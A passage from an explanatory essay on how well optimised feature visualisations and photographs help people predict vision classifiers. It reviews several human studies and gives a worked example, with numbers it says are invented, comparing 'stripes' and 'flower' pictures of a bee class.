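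The 323 crowdworkers gained much less from the images here. Accuracy was 60% without reference images, about 67% with optimised images and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included photographs. The optimised images therefore added about 7 percentage points by the formula above. Ignoring the unit and always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

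These results count against Olah and colleagues' claim that optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do. The images could still be faithful, since a fixed square may cover only part of the relevant feature, or cover something else as well, and people may fail to understand a faithful picture.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two different photographs on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. For every network, accuracy was around 80% with photographs and lower with optimised images. The optimised images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were much more helpful than those for an ordinary one, but still less helpful than photographs.

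The most worrying result is that accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance when the task was made slightly harder. In the standard task, the two photographs were among the strongest and weakest activators in all of ImageNet. The harder version, run on two networks, used photographs from slightly less extreme levels, starting at the 99th percentile. Participants had learned something about the extremes but very little about the levels just below them, as one would expect from the theorems about maxima.

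Optimised images also reveal little about what lowers a unit's activation. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports an experiment in which 48 participants saw images that strongly activated a feature. They could pick out another such image in every layer tested but had difficulty finding the image that inhibited the feature most. A class picture for "bee" shows what raises the bee score, so it may leave out something that leads the classifier to reject "bee".

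### From single units to whole classes

Almost all of this evidence concerns individual units inside a network. A class score is also a single output, but it has a name, which changes the test because people can make some predictions from the name alone. For example, they can guess that covering the bee in an image will lower the bee score without first seeing a synthetic image.

Fel and colleagues' study of class scores shows how much the name can matter. Participants chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the network would favour, for classes of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that in a pilot with 42 people, even those shown no class pictures were right 83% of the time, because of where the squares were. Such a task leaves little room for any explanation to help.

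In the main study, with data from 174 participants, people did better with MACO's images than with those from Olah and colleagues' older method, which gave no significant improvement over having no images. This is some of the best evidence that an optimised class picture can help people predict a classifier. It also shows that a recognisable procedure and a good theory don't guarantee a useful picture. Görgün and colleagues' later test of class scores was too easy to add much evidence.

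*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested the design of these tasks by repeating the choice between two photographs, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been right half of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the options. The ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret in the 2023 results, at 83% against 80%, but the vision transformer comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these baselines.

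Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. People either clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. People gave DINO-v2's features the highest confidence ratings but were worst at locating them, so confidence was a poor measure of understanding. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. The features also came from sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many directions, and not from class scores.

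A blinded pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured a different property, how clearly a set of images shows a common concept. Four people and two AI models rated image sets for 100 features, and the paper's own method scored higher than MACO and DiffExplainer. These ratings can help in choosing readable pictures, but a very clear picture can still lead to wrong predictions.

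Automatic tests cannot replace studies with people for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that measures computed without people did not reflect what helped them. But one human study cannot establish whether an explanation is useful for every purpose. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for explaining single predictions with 1,150 participants and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely across three realistic tasks.

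### Two conflicting pictures of a bee

Suppose we have two pictures of one classifier's "bee" class. Activation maximisation gave a frame full of black and yellow stripes, and a representation set gave a large pale flower with a dark smudge on it. The following procedure compares the two pictures on the same photographs.

1. Recompute both pictures from about ten starting points, and once more with random weights. Set aside details that come and go, and treat anything that survives the random weights with suspicion.
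2. Write down what each picture implies about real photographs, before testing anything. Each prediction should name a kind of photograph, an edit and the expected change in score. Predictions on which the pictures disagree are the most useful.
3. Make the edits and their controls on photographs that neither method used, and record the bee score and the label.
4. Score the predictions separately for each question.
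5. Ask people who don't know the results to make the same predictions. One group sees the stripes, another sees the flower, and a third gets only the class name.

Two tests can compare how much the stripes and the flower affect the bee score. The first removes either the flower or the insect's stripes from a bee photograph and measures how far the score falls. The second covers part of a car photograph with a patch of petals or an equally large patch of stripes and measures how far the score rises. Someone who takes the stripes picture as a general account of the class would expect stripes to have the larger effect in both tests, while someone who relies on the flower picture would expect the opposite.

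The following numbers are invented. There are 100 bee photographs and 100 car photographs. In the bee photographs, the flower covers about 40% of the frame and the stripes about 6%. The patches cover 5% of the frame.

| Edit | Change in bee score | Change with the control edit | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the flower from a bee photograph | −2.6 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Remove the stripes from a bee photograph | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
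| Paste petals onto a car photograph | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Paste stripes onto a car photograph | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

The flower picture matches the results on the bee photographs, where removing the flower has more than twice the effect of removing the stripes, and the stripes picture matches the results on the car photographs. These results are consistent because the flower has more effect in an ordinary bee photograph mainly by being much larger, while stripes have more effect per unit of area in both experiments.

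This conclusion assumes that the differences aren't noise. If the gap between the two removals has a standard deviation of 2 across the 100 photographs, the standard error of the mean gap is 0.2, and the observed gap of 1.3 is more than six times that.

Now suppose that three groups of 30 people answer the same questions about individual photographs, with the following invented shares of correct answers.

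| Question | Class name only | Stripes picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which removal lowers the bee score more? | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Which patch raises the bee score more? | 70% | 90% | 40% |

The group given only the class name does badly on the removals question because people expect the insect to matter more than the flower. Compared with this group, people shown the flower picture score 45 points higher on the removals and 30 points lower on the patches. People shown the stripes picture score 10 points lower on the removals and 20 points higher on the patches. Each picture therefore helps with one question and hurts on the other. Averaging the two questions would hide this, because the average gains of 7.5 points for the flower picture and 5 for the stripes picture make both explanations look mediocre and nearly equal.

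The same procedure can also show that a picture is wrong. If removing the flower changed the score no more than the control did, and pasted petals had no effect either, the flower picture would fail both tests. The flower would most likely be there because bees often sit on flowers in the training photographs, and the person should stop using the picture to explain this classifier. If stripes raised the score in the optimised image but not when pasted onto photographs, the stripes picture would still show a way to get a high score, but it would have little to do with how the classifier handles real bees.
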